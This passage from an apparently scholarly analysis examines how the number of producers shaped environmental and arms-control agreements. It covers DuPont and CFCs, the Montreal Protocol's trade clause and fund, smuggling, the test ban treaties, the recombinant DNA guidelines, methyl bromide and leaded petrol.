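DuPont went further in 1988 by announcing that it would stop making CFCs. As late as 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to American senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by between 1.7 and 3 per cent, with losses of up to 6 per cent in winter. McFarland, the panel's only member from industry, joined Steed in recommending that DuPont reduce production. Senior managers accepted the recommendation in less than a week, and the company published its new policy on 24 March.

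DuPont said it had simply followed the science. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial consequences during the week of the decision. The dates give this account some support, because the evidence changed between 4 and 24 March and the market for CFCs can hardly have changed in that time.

The strength of the evidence explains the company's earlier behaviour less well. In 1980 it organised opposition to new rules just after the National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would destroy 16 per cent of the ozone layer. In 1986 it supported limits while scientists still disagreed about what had caused the ozone hole. The prospect of regulation explains this reversal better. Other companies had the same findings in March 1988 but drew different conclusions. Hoechst, the largest German producer, did not endorse a complete phase-out until December, and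 most industries that used CFCs continued to defend the original Montreal limits.

After the panel reported its findings, DuPont's managers knew that stricter rules would follow. The vice-president for external affairs argued that another producer would announce a phase-out if DuPont did not, and he wanted DuPont to get most of the credit. The decision to phase out CFCs was also easier than it would have been a few years earlier, because the company had been preparing to sell substitutes since 1986. CFCs accounted for only 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue in 1987 and, according to Falkner, 0.5 per cent of Hoechst's sales. Neither company depended on them to survive. A producer that sold little else might have fought restrictions much harder, even in an industry with the same HHI.

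A much harsher critique by the environmental group Greenpeace, *Du Pont*, describes the company's strategy as denying the problem, delaying regulation, dominating the market for replacements and dumping old products in poorer countries. It quotes Joseph Glas, who ran the division that made CFCs, as seeing "a tremendous market potential" in their regulation. It also quotes Mostafa Tolba, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme, who thought that chemical companies had supported the treaty because their patents on CFCs had expired and the replacements would be more profitable. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that the patents did not influence the decision.

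There is good evidence for the denial and delay, and Glas's remark shows that managers understood what they might gain. But a company that had planned from the beginning to dominate the market for substitutes would probably not have stopped researching them in the early 1980s. DuPont seems to have responded to the rules it expected at the time, defending CFCs when it expected none and trying to shape and profit from rules it thought were coming.

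### Few producers and many users

Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, distinguish two regulatory situations. In a "Stiglerian" situation, named after the economist George Stigler, the regulated companies benefit from a rule and many other people share its cost. The companies lobby for the rule, and it tends to last. In an "Olsonian" situation, named after Mancur Olson, a few companies bear the cost and many people share the benefits. The companies have a strong reason to fight the rule, while each person who benefits has little reason to defend it. Oye and Maxwell suggest that governments can compensate the losers in an Olsonian situation so that they, like the companies in a Stiglerian one, have an interest in the rule.

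A hypothetical example shows why the number of parties matters. Suppose a rule would earn five producers $20 million each and cost 100,000 users $2,000 each. The users would lose $200 million in total, twice what the producers would gain. But if effective lobbying costs $50,000, only the producers have a reason to lobby. If the rule would instead cost each producer $20 million and save each user $2,000, the same five companies would lobby against it, and their small number would make restraint less likely.

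Before 1986 the leading CFC producers used their influence against regulation, and after 1986 DuPont used its influence in favour of it. Concentration made the producers more powerful in both periods. Their position on regulation depended on the profits they expected from CFCs and from substitutes, and on what they thought governments and competitors would do.

Having few producers did help once their interests began to change. In Falkner's account, DuPont's 1986 announcement broke the industry's united opposition, which one company among hundreds could hardly have done. Its 1988 decision had a similar effect on the campaign against a complete phase-out. The producers also cooperated fairly easily after the treaty. In late 1987 and early 1988, thirteen of them set up joint programmes to test whether the substitutes were toxic or harmful to the environment. Epstein, Pérez and colleagues (2014),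 in *Governing the invisible commons*, also count the small number of major producers among the causes of the treaty's success. However, they think it worked in combination with others, including better science and the availability of substitutes, and they are cautious about drawing conclusions from a single case.

The users had less influence over the treaty because they were varied. They ranged from electronics manufacturers to small businesses that repaired refrigerators, and most took little part in the debate before 1987. For many of them, CFCs were too small a cost to be worth a long political fight. Users had more power as customers, since they could refuse to buy the substitutes. European aerosol companies chose hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than the chemical industry's replacements. Electronics companies found ways to clean circuit boards without CFCs or to avoid cleaning them.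 World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, and DuPont lost much of its most profitable remaining CFC business.

Refrigeration companies worked more closely with the chemical producers and mostly adopted their substitutes. Well-organised users could also slow the change. DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, but American carmakers pointed out that 140 million cars on the road needed them for air conditioning. The government asked DuPont to keep making them for another year, although both the government and DuPont had been trying to speed up the phase-out.

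Maxwell and Briscoe call the large producers joint winners from the treaty, while Falkner thinks it was only a second-best outcome for them. The disagreement depends partly on what the treaty is compared with. It probably left DuPont better off than a strict American law that did not apply to its European competitors, but it may have left the company worse off than if nobody had discovered the damage to ozone. DuPont also gained less than its managers had hoped, because many customers bought neither CFCs nor the new chemicals. The case therefore fit Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation for their own benefit more clearly in 1986, when DuPont made its choice, than it seemed to a decade later.

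### Whether governments would have acted anyway

Barrett argues that the industrial countries wanted a ban whatever others did, because its benefits were very large relative to its costs. If he is right, the producers played a much smaller role, the industrial countries did not face a prisoner's dilemma, and their number did not matter. The difficulty was then to persuade poorer countries to join and to keep production from moving to countries outside the treaty, and the treaty's trade restrictions addressed both problems.

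The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that complying with the treaty would have been worthwhile for the United States even if no other country had complied. American officials expected the treaty's benefits, mostly from protecting Americans' health, to far exceed its costs. The United States had accounted for almost half of world CFC use in the mid-1970s, so its cuts could make a large difference. This resembles Olson's privileged group, with the United States as the dominant member. In this account, concentration mattered among the countries that used CFCs, not among the companies that made them.

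Studies of what countries actually did are less conclusive. *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997) found that cuts in CFC emissions during the late 1980s were consistent with each country acting in its own interest. Richer countries cut more, as one would expect if each was paying for its own protection. But *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?* (Wagner, 2009) showed that most of the emissions data behind this result were estimates, and that they overstated the cuts compared with what countries had reported to the United Nations.

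*The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* instead projects what would have happened without the treaty. Using data from about 30 countries over 13 years, it finds that CFC production tended to rise with a country's income until that income reached about $16,000 per person, in 1986 dollars, and then to fall. Based on this pattern, world production would have tripled over the next fifty years. If the pattern would have continued, the projection is strong evidence that the treaty made a difference. It is weaker evidence against Barrett's claim about industrial countries, since the study finds that developing countries bore the greatest costs of the treaty.

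The history before 1987 is a bigger problem for a simple version of Barrett's argument. No government of a major producing country had banned all uses of CFCs by then. The United States had acted alone on aerosols but left most other uses unrestricted, and Britain and France resisted strong international limits. These governments may not yet have recognised that a ban was in their interest, because the clearest evidence of damage came only with the ozone hole and the Trends Panel. Sunstein similarly bases his explanation on the costs and benefits that officials perceived at the time.

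Governments also relied on the chemical companies for cost estimates. As long as DuPont and other producers insisted that CFCs were hard to replace, a ban looked expensive. In 1986 the industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years, which greatly strengthened the case for a phase-out. Barrett may therefore be right that the industrial countries had good reasons to act alone. The producers may still have been critical, as Maxwell and Briscoe argue, because a few companies knew most about the alternatives and what they told governments affected how costly restraint appeared.

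### The London amendments of 1990

The original Montreal Protocol left open whether and when governments would eliminate CFCs. This time a European producer, Hoechst, moved first, promising in April 1989 to stop production by 1995. Solvay, Germany's only other producer, adopted the same date. Hoechst was under pressure from Greenpeace, but it was also moving from cheap bulk chemicals to more profitable specialised ones, much as DuPont had done. Germany then pushed the European Community towards an earlier phase-out. By the time the parties met in London in June 1990, the Community wanted to end the use of CFCs in 1997, while the United States and Japan preferred 2000.

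These positions partly reflected what the leading companies thought they could manage. Hoechst was ready for an early date, but DuPont doubted that a complete phase-out by 1997 was possible. The parties settled on 2000 for CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride, a related chemical. They also called for an end to the use of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) by 2040, and if possible by 2020, but did not make these dates binding. HCFCs were substitutes that did less damage to ozone, and DuPont and others had invested in them. The producers had argued that customers would be slower to give up CFCs if the replacements might soon be banned too.

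The makers of methyl chloroform, an industrial solvent, were less successful. Despite their lobbying, the London amendments required countries to phase it out by 2005. The US industry was even more concentrated. EPA's production allowances for 1989 gave Dow 53 per cent, Vulcan 28 per cent and PPG 18 per cent, for an HHI of about 3,980. But these companies could do little to resist once electronics manufacturers had shown that they could do without such solvents. Experts advising the parties had concluded that users could eliminate 90 to 95 per cent of ozone-depleting solvents by 2000.

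Developing countries objected that they had done little to cause the damage, since industrial countries consumed more than 80 per cent of CFCs. They got a fund to help with their costs and a promise of access to the new technology. But the parties rejected a requirement for companies to license that technology, so DuPont and the other large producers kept control of the substitutes that smaller manufacturers would need.

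## Parties outside the agreement and later entrants

DuPont and Hoechst could promise to stop making CFCs, but they could not prevent a new factory in India or China from making them. The test ban and the recombinant DNA rules also left out parties that could already carry out the restricted activity or soon would be able to. New entrants ruined many cartels, so how an agreement treats outsiders may matter as much as how many parties founded it.

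### Why outsiders may gain from restraint

When the members of an agreement make less of a product, its price usually rises. Suppose a chemical sells for $1.00 a kilogram and costs a company outside the agreement $0.90 to make. If the members' cuts raise the price to $1.50, that company's profit rises from $0.10 a kilogram to $0.60. Companies that had never made the chemical may then find it worth building a factory, and their output would offset some of the members' cuts.

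Governments may be less likely to reach an environmental agreement if they expect parties to cheat or newcomers to enter. In *Addressing Global Environmental Externalities*, the economist Libecap (2013) lists this expectation among four obstacles to agreement, and offers it as a hypothesis to test.

Barrett also describes the usual test of whether an agreement is stable: no member would do better by leaving, and no outsider would do better by joining. An agreement with very few members can pass this test. In his example, only two of five countries sign. If a third joined, its payoff would fall from 6 to 5, although each existing member's payoff would rise from 2 to 5. A penalty for staying out or a payment for joining, if slightly larger than 1, would make joining worthwhile. The same is true for the fourth and fifth countries, since each would also lose 1 by joining. If all five joined,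 each would receive 11.

A small penalty could therefore produce a large gain, if the members can impose it. But in a market like the one for the invented chemical, the necessary penalty grows as the members cut more deeply and the price rises.

### Trade limits and payments in the Montreal Protocol

The original protocol made a generous offer to developing countries, giving them ten extra years as long as they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. India and China together had nearly 1.9 billion people in 1987, so this ceiling would have allowed them about 570,000 tonnes a year. That is 70 per cent of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that companies reported making in 1987, according to the production figures in McDonald. The two countries were still far below the ceiling, but one estimate at the time was that they would account for a third of world consumption by 2008.

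The penalty for staying out was that members could trade the controlled chemicals only with other members. McDonald notes that the restrictions also covered goods such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and that the treaty discouraged members from giving outsiders the technology or loans to build CFC plants. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) argue in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* that these barriers put pressure on every country because nearly all the main producers and users had signed. Much of the use in developing countries also took place in factories that were owned by multinational companies based in member states or that exported to rich countries. The logic is sound, although some of these writers had helped to run the treaty and may be inclined to admire it.

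The trade clause was a strong penalty because CFC consumption was concentrated among the treaty's members. They accounted for two-thirds of world consumption from the first day, so a country that stayed outside would lose access to most of the market. Without the clause, deeper cuts by members would have made it more profitable to stay outside. Instead, outsiders lost more customers as each new country joined.

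The clause worked less well against a country that could supply itself. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, notes that Mexico was the only developing country with CFC factories to sign at first. China and India also had factories, and large home markets. If they had stayed out and sold to other non-members, they could have created a rival trading bloc, and the clause might have kept countries away from the treaty. When governments were negotiating the London amendments, the only major CFC users in the developing world that had joined were Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela.

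So the members set up the Multilateral Fund in the London amendments of 1990 to cover the extra cost to developing countries of giving up the controlled chemicals. Fourteen states run the fund, half of them developing countries, and a contested decision needs a majority in each half. DeSombre reports that China joined the agreement immediately, India and Brazil followed in 1992, and almost all other developing countries eventually joined. By early 1999 rich countries had contributed more than $847 million to the fund.

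China and India refused to join when the treaty already included the ten-year delay and the trade limits, and they joined after the members added the Fund. This order of events is good evidence that the money mattered. It is weaker evidence that money alone would have been enough, because no country was ever offered payment without also facing the threat to its trade.

Payment also gave countries a reason to expand production before cutting it. A government lost little by expanding factories that it expected the Fund to pay to close, and higher consumption in the 1990s raised the level at which its consumption would later be frozen. In 1996 China asked for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The Fund's committee responded by refusing to pay for plants built after August 1995 and by requiring countries to show that their total consumption would fall. But China's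 position had become very strong, because the phase-out in rich countries had concentrated the industry in this later entrant, which made 90 per cent of the world's halons by the end of the decade. Malaysia, a much smaller user, said in 1999 that it would have to delay its own phase-out until more money arrived.

### Smuggled CFCs and the return of CFC-11

Private traders could still profit from smuggling CFCs after governments joined the treaty. The United States taxed CFCs from 1990 to encourage customers to switch, and by 1995 the tax on CFC-11 had risen from $1.37 to $5.35 a pound. Legal CFCs came to cost at least ten times as much as illegal ones. The main demand came from drivers with old air conditioners, who would otherwise have paid $200 to $800 to convert them. A garage that bought smuggled CFCs could charge less than its competitors and still make up to $2,000 on a canister.

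Smugglers could find supplies easily because developing countries could still make CFCs legally and Russia had extra time to stop. Some smugglers declared that a cargo was only passing through an American port and then sold it there. Others labelled new CFCs as recycled, which inspectors could hardly disprove. DeSombre cites an industry estimate that up to 20 per cent of the CFCs in use may have come from the black market. Nobody could measure the black market well, and legal sellers had an interest in making it sound large. Companies that were losing business to smugglers also helped the authorities by reporting them.

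DeSombre expected the smuggling to decline as old cars left the road, and thought the tax had helped the ozone layer more than the smuggling had harmed it. The parties also agreed in 1997 to license all trade in the controlled chemicals. These measures addressed the movement of CFCs across borders, but a later breach began inside a member state.

Developing countries had to end CFC production by 2010, and governments reported almost none after that date. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, a chemist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported in the journal *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had fallen only about half as fast since 2012 as before. Old insulating foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, but the leakage should gradually decline. They calculated that annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter. The difference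 in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, suggesting a source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 also rose together with other industrial gases that the wind carried from East Asia. Someone in East Asia had most likely started making CFC-11 again.

In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The next year Matthew Rigby, an atmospheric chemist at the University of Bristol, and an international team combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of the wind. They found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This rise explained roughly half of the global increase. Few stations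 elsewhere were well placed to locate the rest.

The Chinese government inspected foam makers and closed illegal plants. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their average for 2008 to 2012.

China had been a party to the Montreal Protocol since 1991 and had received money from its Fund, but this was not enough to control small companies that could save money by cheating. The detection was impressive but slow, taking about six years from the start of the rise in emissions to publication. By the discount-factor formula for equal firms, an agreement with that delay could sustain cooperation between only two firms if they discount the future at 10 per cent a year. The Protocol survived with nearly 200 parties. The simplest explanation is that most of them no longer gained anything from CFCs because their industries had already switched to alternatives.

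### French and Chinese tests after 1963

The test ban had neither a trade clause nor a fund. Its authors tried an offer on France and considered threats against China.

The United States began its approach to France before the Moscow talks. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes instructions to Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Paris, to tell the French foreign minister that, if a test ban came within reach, it would be necessary "to take account of the needs of France". During the final stage, Kennedy asked de Gaulle to keep the French position open while their governments looked for a new understanding (Kennedy, in *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*). The offer was vague, perhaps deliberately. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*, Bohlen worried about the "fuzziness" of a passage in the draft on sharing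 nuclear information, because he thought the French might later use it against the Americans if the real offer turned out to be narrow.

De Gaulle answered at a press conference on 29 July. Three days later Kennedy told reporters that he had received no other reply (NZPA-Reuter, *U.S. May Offer Nuclear Assistance To France*). George Ball, the under secretary of state, had opposed the offer from the start. In *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle* (1963), he advised Kennedy on 8 August that the French president would accept help only without political conditions. Unconditional help cannot bring an outsider into an agreement, because the outsider can accept it without joining.

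China's leaders had even less reason to sign the treaty, which they called "a dirty fraud" and an American–Russian alliance, as Time's *Cold War* reported in 1963. Khrushchev told Harriman that it would be "a long time" before Beijing had its own bombs, but American officials were more worried. William Foster, Kennedy's arms-control chief, later told a historian that the president had been willing to "consider politically dangerous moves" to force China to comply. The remark stayed secret until 1994. Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* describes it as well as a wider effort that included spy flights, satellites and talks with Moscow about joint action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy seriously considered a military strike.

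His successor, Lyndon Johnson, decided against a confrontation. Burr and Richelson explain that by the time China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964, Johnson's advisers had concluded that the United States could tolerate a nuclear China and that a crisis just before a presidential election would be unwise. Using force to penalize China would have endangered the members far more than the Chinese tests did.

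Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* gives figures for each country's nuclear tests before and after the treaty. The first two columns include a few underwater tests.

| Country | In the atmosphere, to 1963 | In the atmosphere, from 1964 | Underground, to 1963 | Underground, from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 217 | 0 | 132 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 0 | 2 | 494 |
| United Kingdom | 21 | 0 | 2 | 22 |
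| France | 4 | 46 | 5 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 23 | 0 | 22 |
| India, Pakistan and North Korea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 461 | 69 | 141 | 1,387 |

France tested only underground from 1962 to 1965, so it was already within the treaty's limits. In 1966 it moved its programme to the Pacific and tested in the air there until 1974. China tested in the air until 1980. Neither country has signed the treaty, although both now observe its limits. France stopped because of pressure from its Pacific neighbours Australia and New Zealand, which had taken it to the International Court of Justice, rather than because of any rule in the treaty.

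France and China, which stayed outside the agreement, carried out 69 tests in the atmosphere, against 461 by all countries before 1964. The agreement failed to protect people who lived downwind of those tests, but it survived. In *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22*, written in 1963, Ball saw little reason to think that the Soviet Union would withdraw because of a French explosion. A cut in CFC production makes other producers' CFCs more valuable, but superpower restraint had not made French tests more valuable. France and China wanted to learn things that the three members already knew, and a few dozen tests did not threaten the members' lead. The founders of an agreement can tolerate outsiders in this way only if the outsiders are well behind.

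The treaty did not ban underground testing. Countries exploded 1,387 devices underground from 1964 onward, more than twice as many as in all earlier tests of any kind. The three original members were responsible for 86 per cent of these underground explosions. They, rather than outsiders, had left this gap in the treaty for their own use, and newcomers could use it too. India, for example, had signed the treaty, and its first test in 1974 was underground. Kimball and Boese add that the treaty's success made the gap harder to close, because people worried less about testing once the fallout had diminished.

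### The comprehensive ban and its 44 required states

In 1988 six of the later members (Mexico, Indonesia, Peru, Sri Lanka, Yugoslavia and Venezuela) proposed amending the 1963 treaty to cover underground tests as well. Enough members supported them to force a conference, which met in January 1991. The United States, one of the three countries with a veto, made clear it would block any change, as *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* recounts.

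Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a large membership does not give every government a veto over faster cuts. A two-thirds majority of members can bring forward the deadlines for chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new dates bind even those who voted against them. Since 1990 that majority has had to include most of the developing members and most of the others.

Governments negotiated a separate Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996, in a conference that required unanimity. The talks ended on 9 August 1996 without unanimous agreement, so supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) calls this an unusual ending. The vote allowed the treaty to be adopted despite the holdouts, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states, all of which had certain nuclear facilities,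 have signed and ratified it. Any one of them can therefore still block it.

The 1963 treaty needed only three ratifications. If each required state independently had a 98 per cent chance of ratifying, there would be a 94 per cent chance that all three ratified, but only a 41 per cent chance that all 44 did. Real governments do not decide independently, and many of the 44 were never in doubt. Still, a long list of required states can block an agreement that nearly everyone supports.

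By September 2026, 188 states had signed the comprehensive treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The latest was Tonga, in July (CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026)). Tonga has no bombs to test, so its ratification did nothing to bring the treaty into force. Of the 44 required states, 35 have ratified. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* names the other nine:

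- India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not signed;
- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States, which have signed but not ratified;
- Russia, which ratified and then withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. Opponents argued that it would make American weapons harder to modernise and that other countries could cheat without detection. Much the same objection about cheating had stopped a full test ban under Kennedy.

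The drafters had a good reason for requiring so many states to ratify. A country that gives up testing wants to know that its rivals will too, and the long list prevents any country from being bound while a potential rival is free to test. The founders of the 1963 treaty were able to accept two outsiders. The length of the list is only part of the reason the 1996 treaty is not in force. Requiring only the five long-established nuclear powers would not have been enough, since China, Russia and the United States are all among the nine required states that have not ratified it.

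Most countries have stopped testing nuclear weapons even though the test ban treaty is not in force. Since India and Pakistan last tested in 1998, only North Korea has done so, most recently in September 2017. Stations set up under the treaty monitor for explosions. This restraint has looked less secure lately. In October 2025 President Trump said that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and he accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny. His energy secretary quickly said that no explosions were planned, and none had followed by September 2026. But the United Nations' disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned in August 2026 that any new test could lead other countries to respond in kind (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Until the treaty takes effect, each government's restraint depends mainly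 on what it expects the others to do.

### Companies and the recombinant DNA guidelines

The biologists at Asilomar could not exclude newcomers and had no money to offer them. The NIH guidelines of 1976 bound laboratories that the NIH funded, but private companies could legally ignore them. Grace reports that others followed the guidelines voluntarily. As with the earlier moratorium, this means only that few serious breaches became known.

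Companies had several reasons to comply with the NIH guidelines. In 1977 Congress was considering bills that would have made rules binding on industry, and a scandal would have helped them pass. Local governments could also impose rules, as Cambridge, Massachusetts, did that year when it made the guidelines compulsory for everyone working with recombinant DNA there, including companies. A firm that ignored the standard universities followed would have found it hard to defend itself in court if its workers fell ill.

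The new companies also needed people and patent licenses that the NIH could influence. Their founders and advisers were often professors with federal grants. In 1978 the NIH decided that universities could license inventions from its recombinant DNA grants only to companies that followed its containment standards. Cohen had earlier attached similar conditions to samples of his plasmid.

Companies may have complied mainly because the guidelines hindered them so little. The guidelines generally forbade cultures of more than ten litres, which would have made it impossible to manufacture a drug, but companies could ask for exceptions and got them. The NIH also let them register their work without revealing trade secrets to competitors. Because the NIH granted the exceptions, there is no way to tell whether companies would have complied if it had refused them.

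In the race to make human insulin, strict rules on one method increased the value of another that avoided them. In 1978 a Harvard group that wanted to use natural human DNA had to travel to a high-containment laboratory in England, where its experiment failed. Genentech, which Boyer had helped to found two years earlier, and its academic partners instead built the gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines restricted less, and succeeded that summer. Unlike the UCSF researchers in the same race, they had not broken any rule.

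Meanwhile, the technique was spreading well beyond the people who had debated its risks. Scientists from other disciplines were moving into the field before Asilomar, and Grace notes that many arrived without established habits of laboratory safety. A few leading molecular biologists could not exert as much peer pressure on these newcomers, or on investors who had never heard of Asilomar.

By then there were fewer restrictions for peers to enforce. The NIH relaxed its guidelines, beginning with a major revision at the end of 1978, as researchers found that their altered bacteria were weak and that DNA moves between species in nature. In 1980 Genentech sold shares to the public and the US Supreme Court allowed patents on living organisms. The largest investments therefore arrived after the strictest rules had gone, and few companies ever had to choose between obeying those rules and keeping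 a valuable product. If the early fears had proved correct and the NIH had kept its original limits, companies outside its control would have had more to gain from ignoring them with each year of new discoveries.

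## Concentrated industries that resisted and larger groups that agreed

The three main agreements all succeeded, so testing the claim requires other cases. Methyl bromide and lead additives for petrol each had even fewer makers than CFCs, and those makers fought restrictions for decades. Almost every country has joined a ban on chemical weapons, and biologists have called for several more research pauses, in fields of very different sizes.

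### Methyl bromide

Strawberry and tomato growers relied heavily on methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil but also destroys ozone. Governments added it to the Montreal Protocol in 1992. It is a close comparison for CFCs because the treaty and most of the governments were the same.

Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, names five companies that made it at that time: Great Lakes Chemical and Ethyl in the United States, Rhône-Poulenc and Atochem in France, and Dead Sea Bromine in Israel. By 2003 three companies (Great Lakes, Dead Sea Bromine and Albemarle, a spin-off from Ethyl) made 75 per cent of the world's supply, according to Lyday, in *Bromine*, a US Geological Survey review. The American consumption allowances in eCFR's *Apportionment of baseline consumption allowances for class I controlled substances* give these shares, based on what each company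 made or imported in 1991:

| Company | Allowance (tonnes) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Lakes | 15,515 | 60.8% | 3,694 |
| Ethyl | 6,380 | 25.0% | 625 |
| AmeriBrom | 3,524 | 13.8% | 191 |
| TriCal | 109 | 0.4% | 0 |
| Total | 25,528 | 100% | about 4,510 |

An HHI of 4,510 is equivalent to 2.2 equal firms, compared with 3.9 for CFC-11. Production was even more concentrated. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) lists production allowances for only Great Lakes and Ethyl, whose shares give an HHI of about 5,860. If concentration alone made restraint easier, methyl bromide should have disappeared faster than CFCs.

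The US government at first wanted to phase out methyl bromide. American law required a phase-out of any chemical more than 0.2 times as harmful to ozone as CFC-11, and scientists then estimated that methyl bromide was 0.7 times as harmful. In 1992 the United States proposed that rich countries stop using it by 2000. France and Israel, which had large producers, opposed any limit, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed only to a freeze. In 1997 they agreed to a full phase-out by 2005 in rich countries and 2015 in developing ones. Congress then delayed the American deadline from 2001 to 2005 to match.

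The methyl bromide producers had no replacement to sell, so they had "no business interest in alternatives", according to Jonathan Banks, who co-chaired the treaty's expert committee on the chemical. Some producers sat on the committee, where they and many users fought for a finding that no alternatives existed. Leaders of the process told the historian Edward Parson, whom Gareau quotes, that they had expected such obstruction from CFC makers in 1989 but never met it once those companies had joined the expert panels. The methyl bromide companies also had a joint lobby in Washington. CorpWatch's *Methyl Bromide Working Group*, a hostile profile by a campaign group, says the lobby built coalitions with growers to keep the chemical in use. The lobby was probably easier to organise because it had few members.

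### How growers won exemptions

The treaty let governments ask for exemptions after the deadline, and the test for methyl bromide was much easier to pass than the test for CFCs. A use of CFCs had to be critical for health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, losing the chemical had to cause "a significant market disruption", and users had to have no technically and economically feasible alternative. The government requesting the exemption was the first to judge whether both conditions were met. The European Union wanted stricter wording but did not get it.

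American growers had two main objections to the phase-out. Backstrom (2016) explains that no alternative was a perfect replacement, and that most of the promising ones cost more and needed more labour. Growers also feared competitors in countries such as Mexico, which had ten more years to use the chemical. Witnesses told Congress that rising use in China would cancel any environmental benefit from American cuts. The later deadlines that helped bring developing countries into the treaty gave growers in rich countries a reason to resist it.

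Growers overstated the case for exemptions. In 1998 the expert committee found alternatives to methyl bromide for 95 per cent of its uses and no crop that needed it. Backstrom agrees that many adequate alternatives existed and that the problem was convincing farmers to use them. The California Strawberry Commission helped pay for the economic research behind the American requests, while a separate study put the final cost to growers at a fraction of the government's estimate. Gareau thinks the price of land and labour and competition from China threatened growers more than the loss of the pesticide did. Still, some growers probably would have lost sales, and a rule about market disruption protects people in that position even if society as a whole would gain.

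In its *2003 Nomination for a Critical Use Exemption for Methyl Bromide* (2003), the US government stressed that it had kept consumption below the treaty's limits. It then asked to use 39 per cent of its 1991 consumption in 2005, the year the phase-out was due. When other governments refused at a meeting in Nairobi in November 2003, the American delegate warned that rejection could "shatter the fragile coalition" at home that made progress in international bodies possible. Gareau reads the warning as a threat to leave the treaty. The parties eventually allowed the United States almost 10,000 tonnes for 2005.

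The exemptions for methyl bromide shrank. Governments' requests fell from more than 140, totalling 18,700 tonnes, for 2005 to just one for 2025, for less than three tonnes at a Canadian strawberry nursery, according to the *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2024) by the treaty's technical advisers. By 2009 the United States held more than 90 per cent of the exempted amount. California strawberry growers and producers of dry-cured pork still had exemptions in 2016, according to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*.

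TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) records that the last request arrived in 2025. But the treaty has never limited the use of methyl bromide to fumigate traded goods against pests, and companies made 8,935 tonnes for that purpose in 2024. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) says that the amount in the atmosphere has stopped falling because this use continues, although safer alternatives exist for much of this fumigation.

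Rich countries ended nearly all CFC production in 1996, nine years after the Montreal conference, but took 33 years to get from the first controls on methyl bromide to the last request for an exemption. This is probably because CFC makers expected to profit from replacements, while methyl bromide makers did not and had the support of well-organised customers. The comparison is imperfect, partly because in 1997 the expert committee lowered its estimate of methyl bromide's harm to ozone from 0.7 to 0.4 of that of CFC-11, which made the chemical easier to defend. The lower figure was still twice the threshold in American law.

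### Leaded petrol

General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up Ethyl in 1924 to sell tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops petrol from burning too early in an engine. That year several workers died of lead poisoning at plants that made it. Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925 while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated. In January 1926 the committee found no good grounds for a ban, and Ethyl resumed sales.

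Ethyl paused sales of its lead additive, experts reviewed the risks, and sales resumed under safety rules, much like the sequence at Asilomar half a century later. Ethyl was the only seller, so the pause required no negotiation. But Ethyl and its owners then paid for much of the research on lead and health for about forty years, and the scientist who led that research defended the product. A sole producer can stop easily, but it may also strongly influence whether anyone finds a reason to stop.

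Ethyl remained the only American maker until DuPont entered in 1948. Two smaller companies, PPG and Nalco, followed in the 1960s. A 1984 appeals court ruling, which Midpage reproduces, gives the 1974 market shares as 38.4 per cent for DuPont, 33.5 for Ethyl, 16.2 for PPG and 11.8 for Nalco. Those shares give an HHI of about 3,000.

The ruling concerned prices. The FTC, the American competition regulator, had accused the four companies of practices that made it easier to keep prices high. It did not claim that they had an agreement, and the judges thought they hardly needed one. Refiners would buy about the same amount at any likely price, so a discount could only reduce the industry's total profit. Nalco and PPG often sold below their list prices, but DuPont and Ethyl chose not to offer discounts and earned far more than the average chemical company. The two leaders found it easy to hold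 back from competing, as the theory of small groups predicts, and doing so protected their income from lead.

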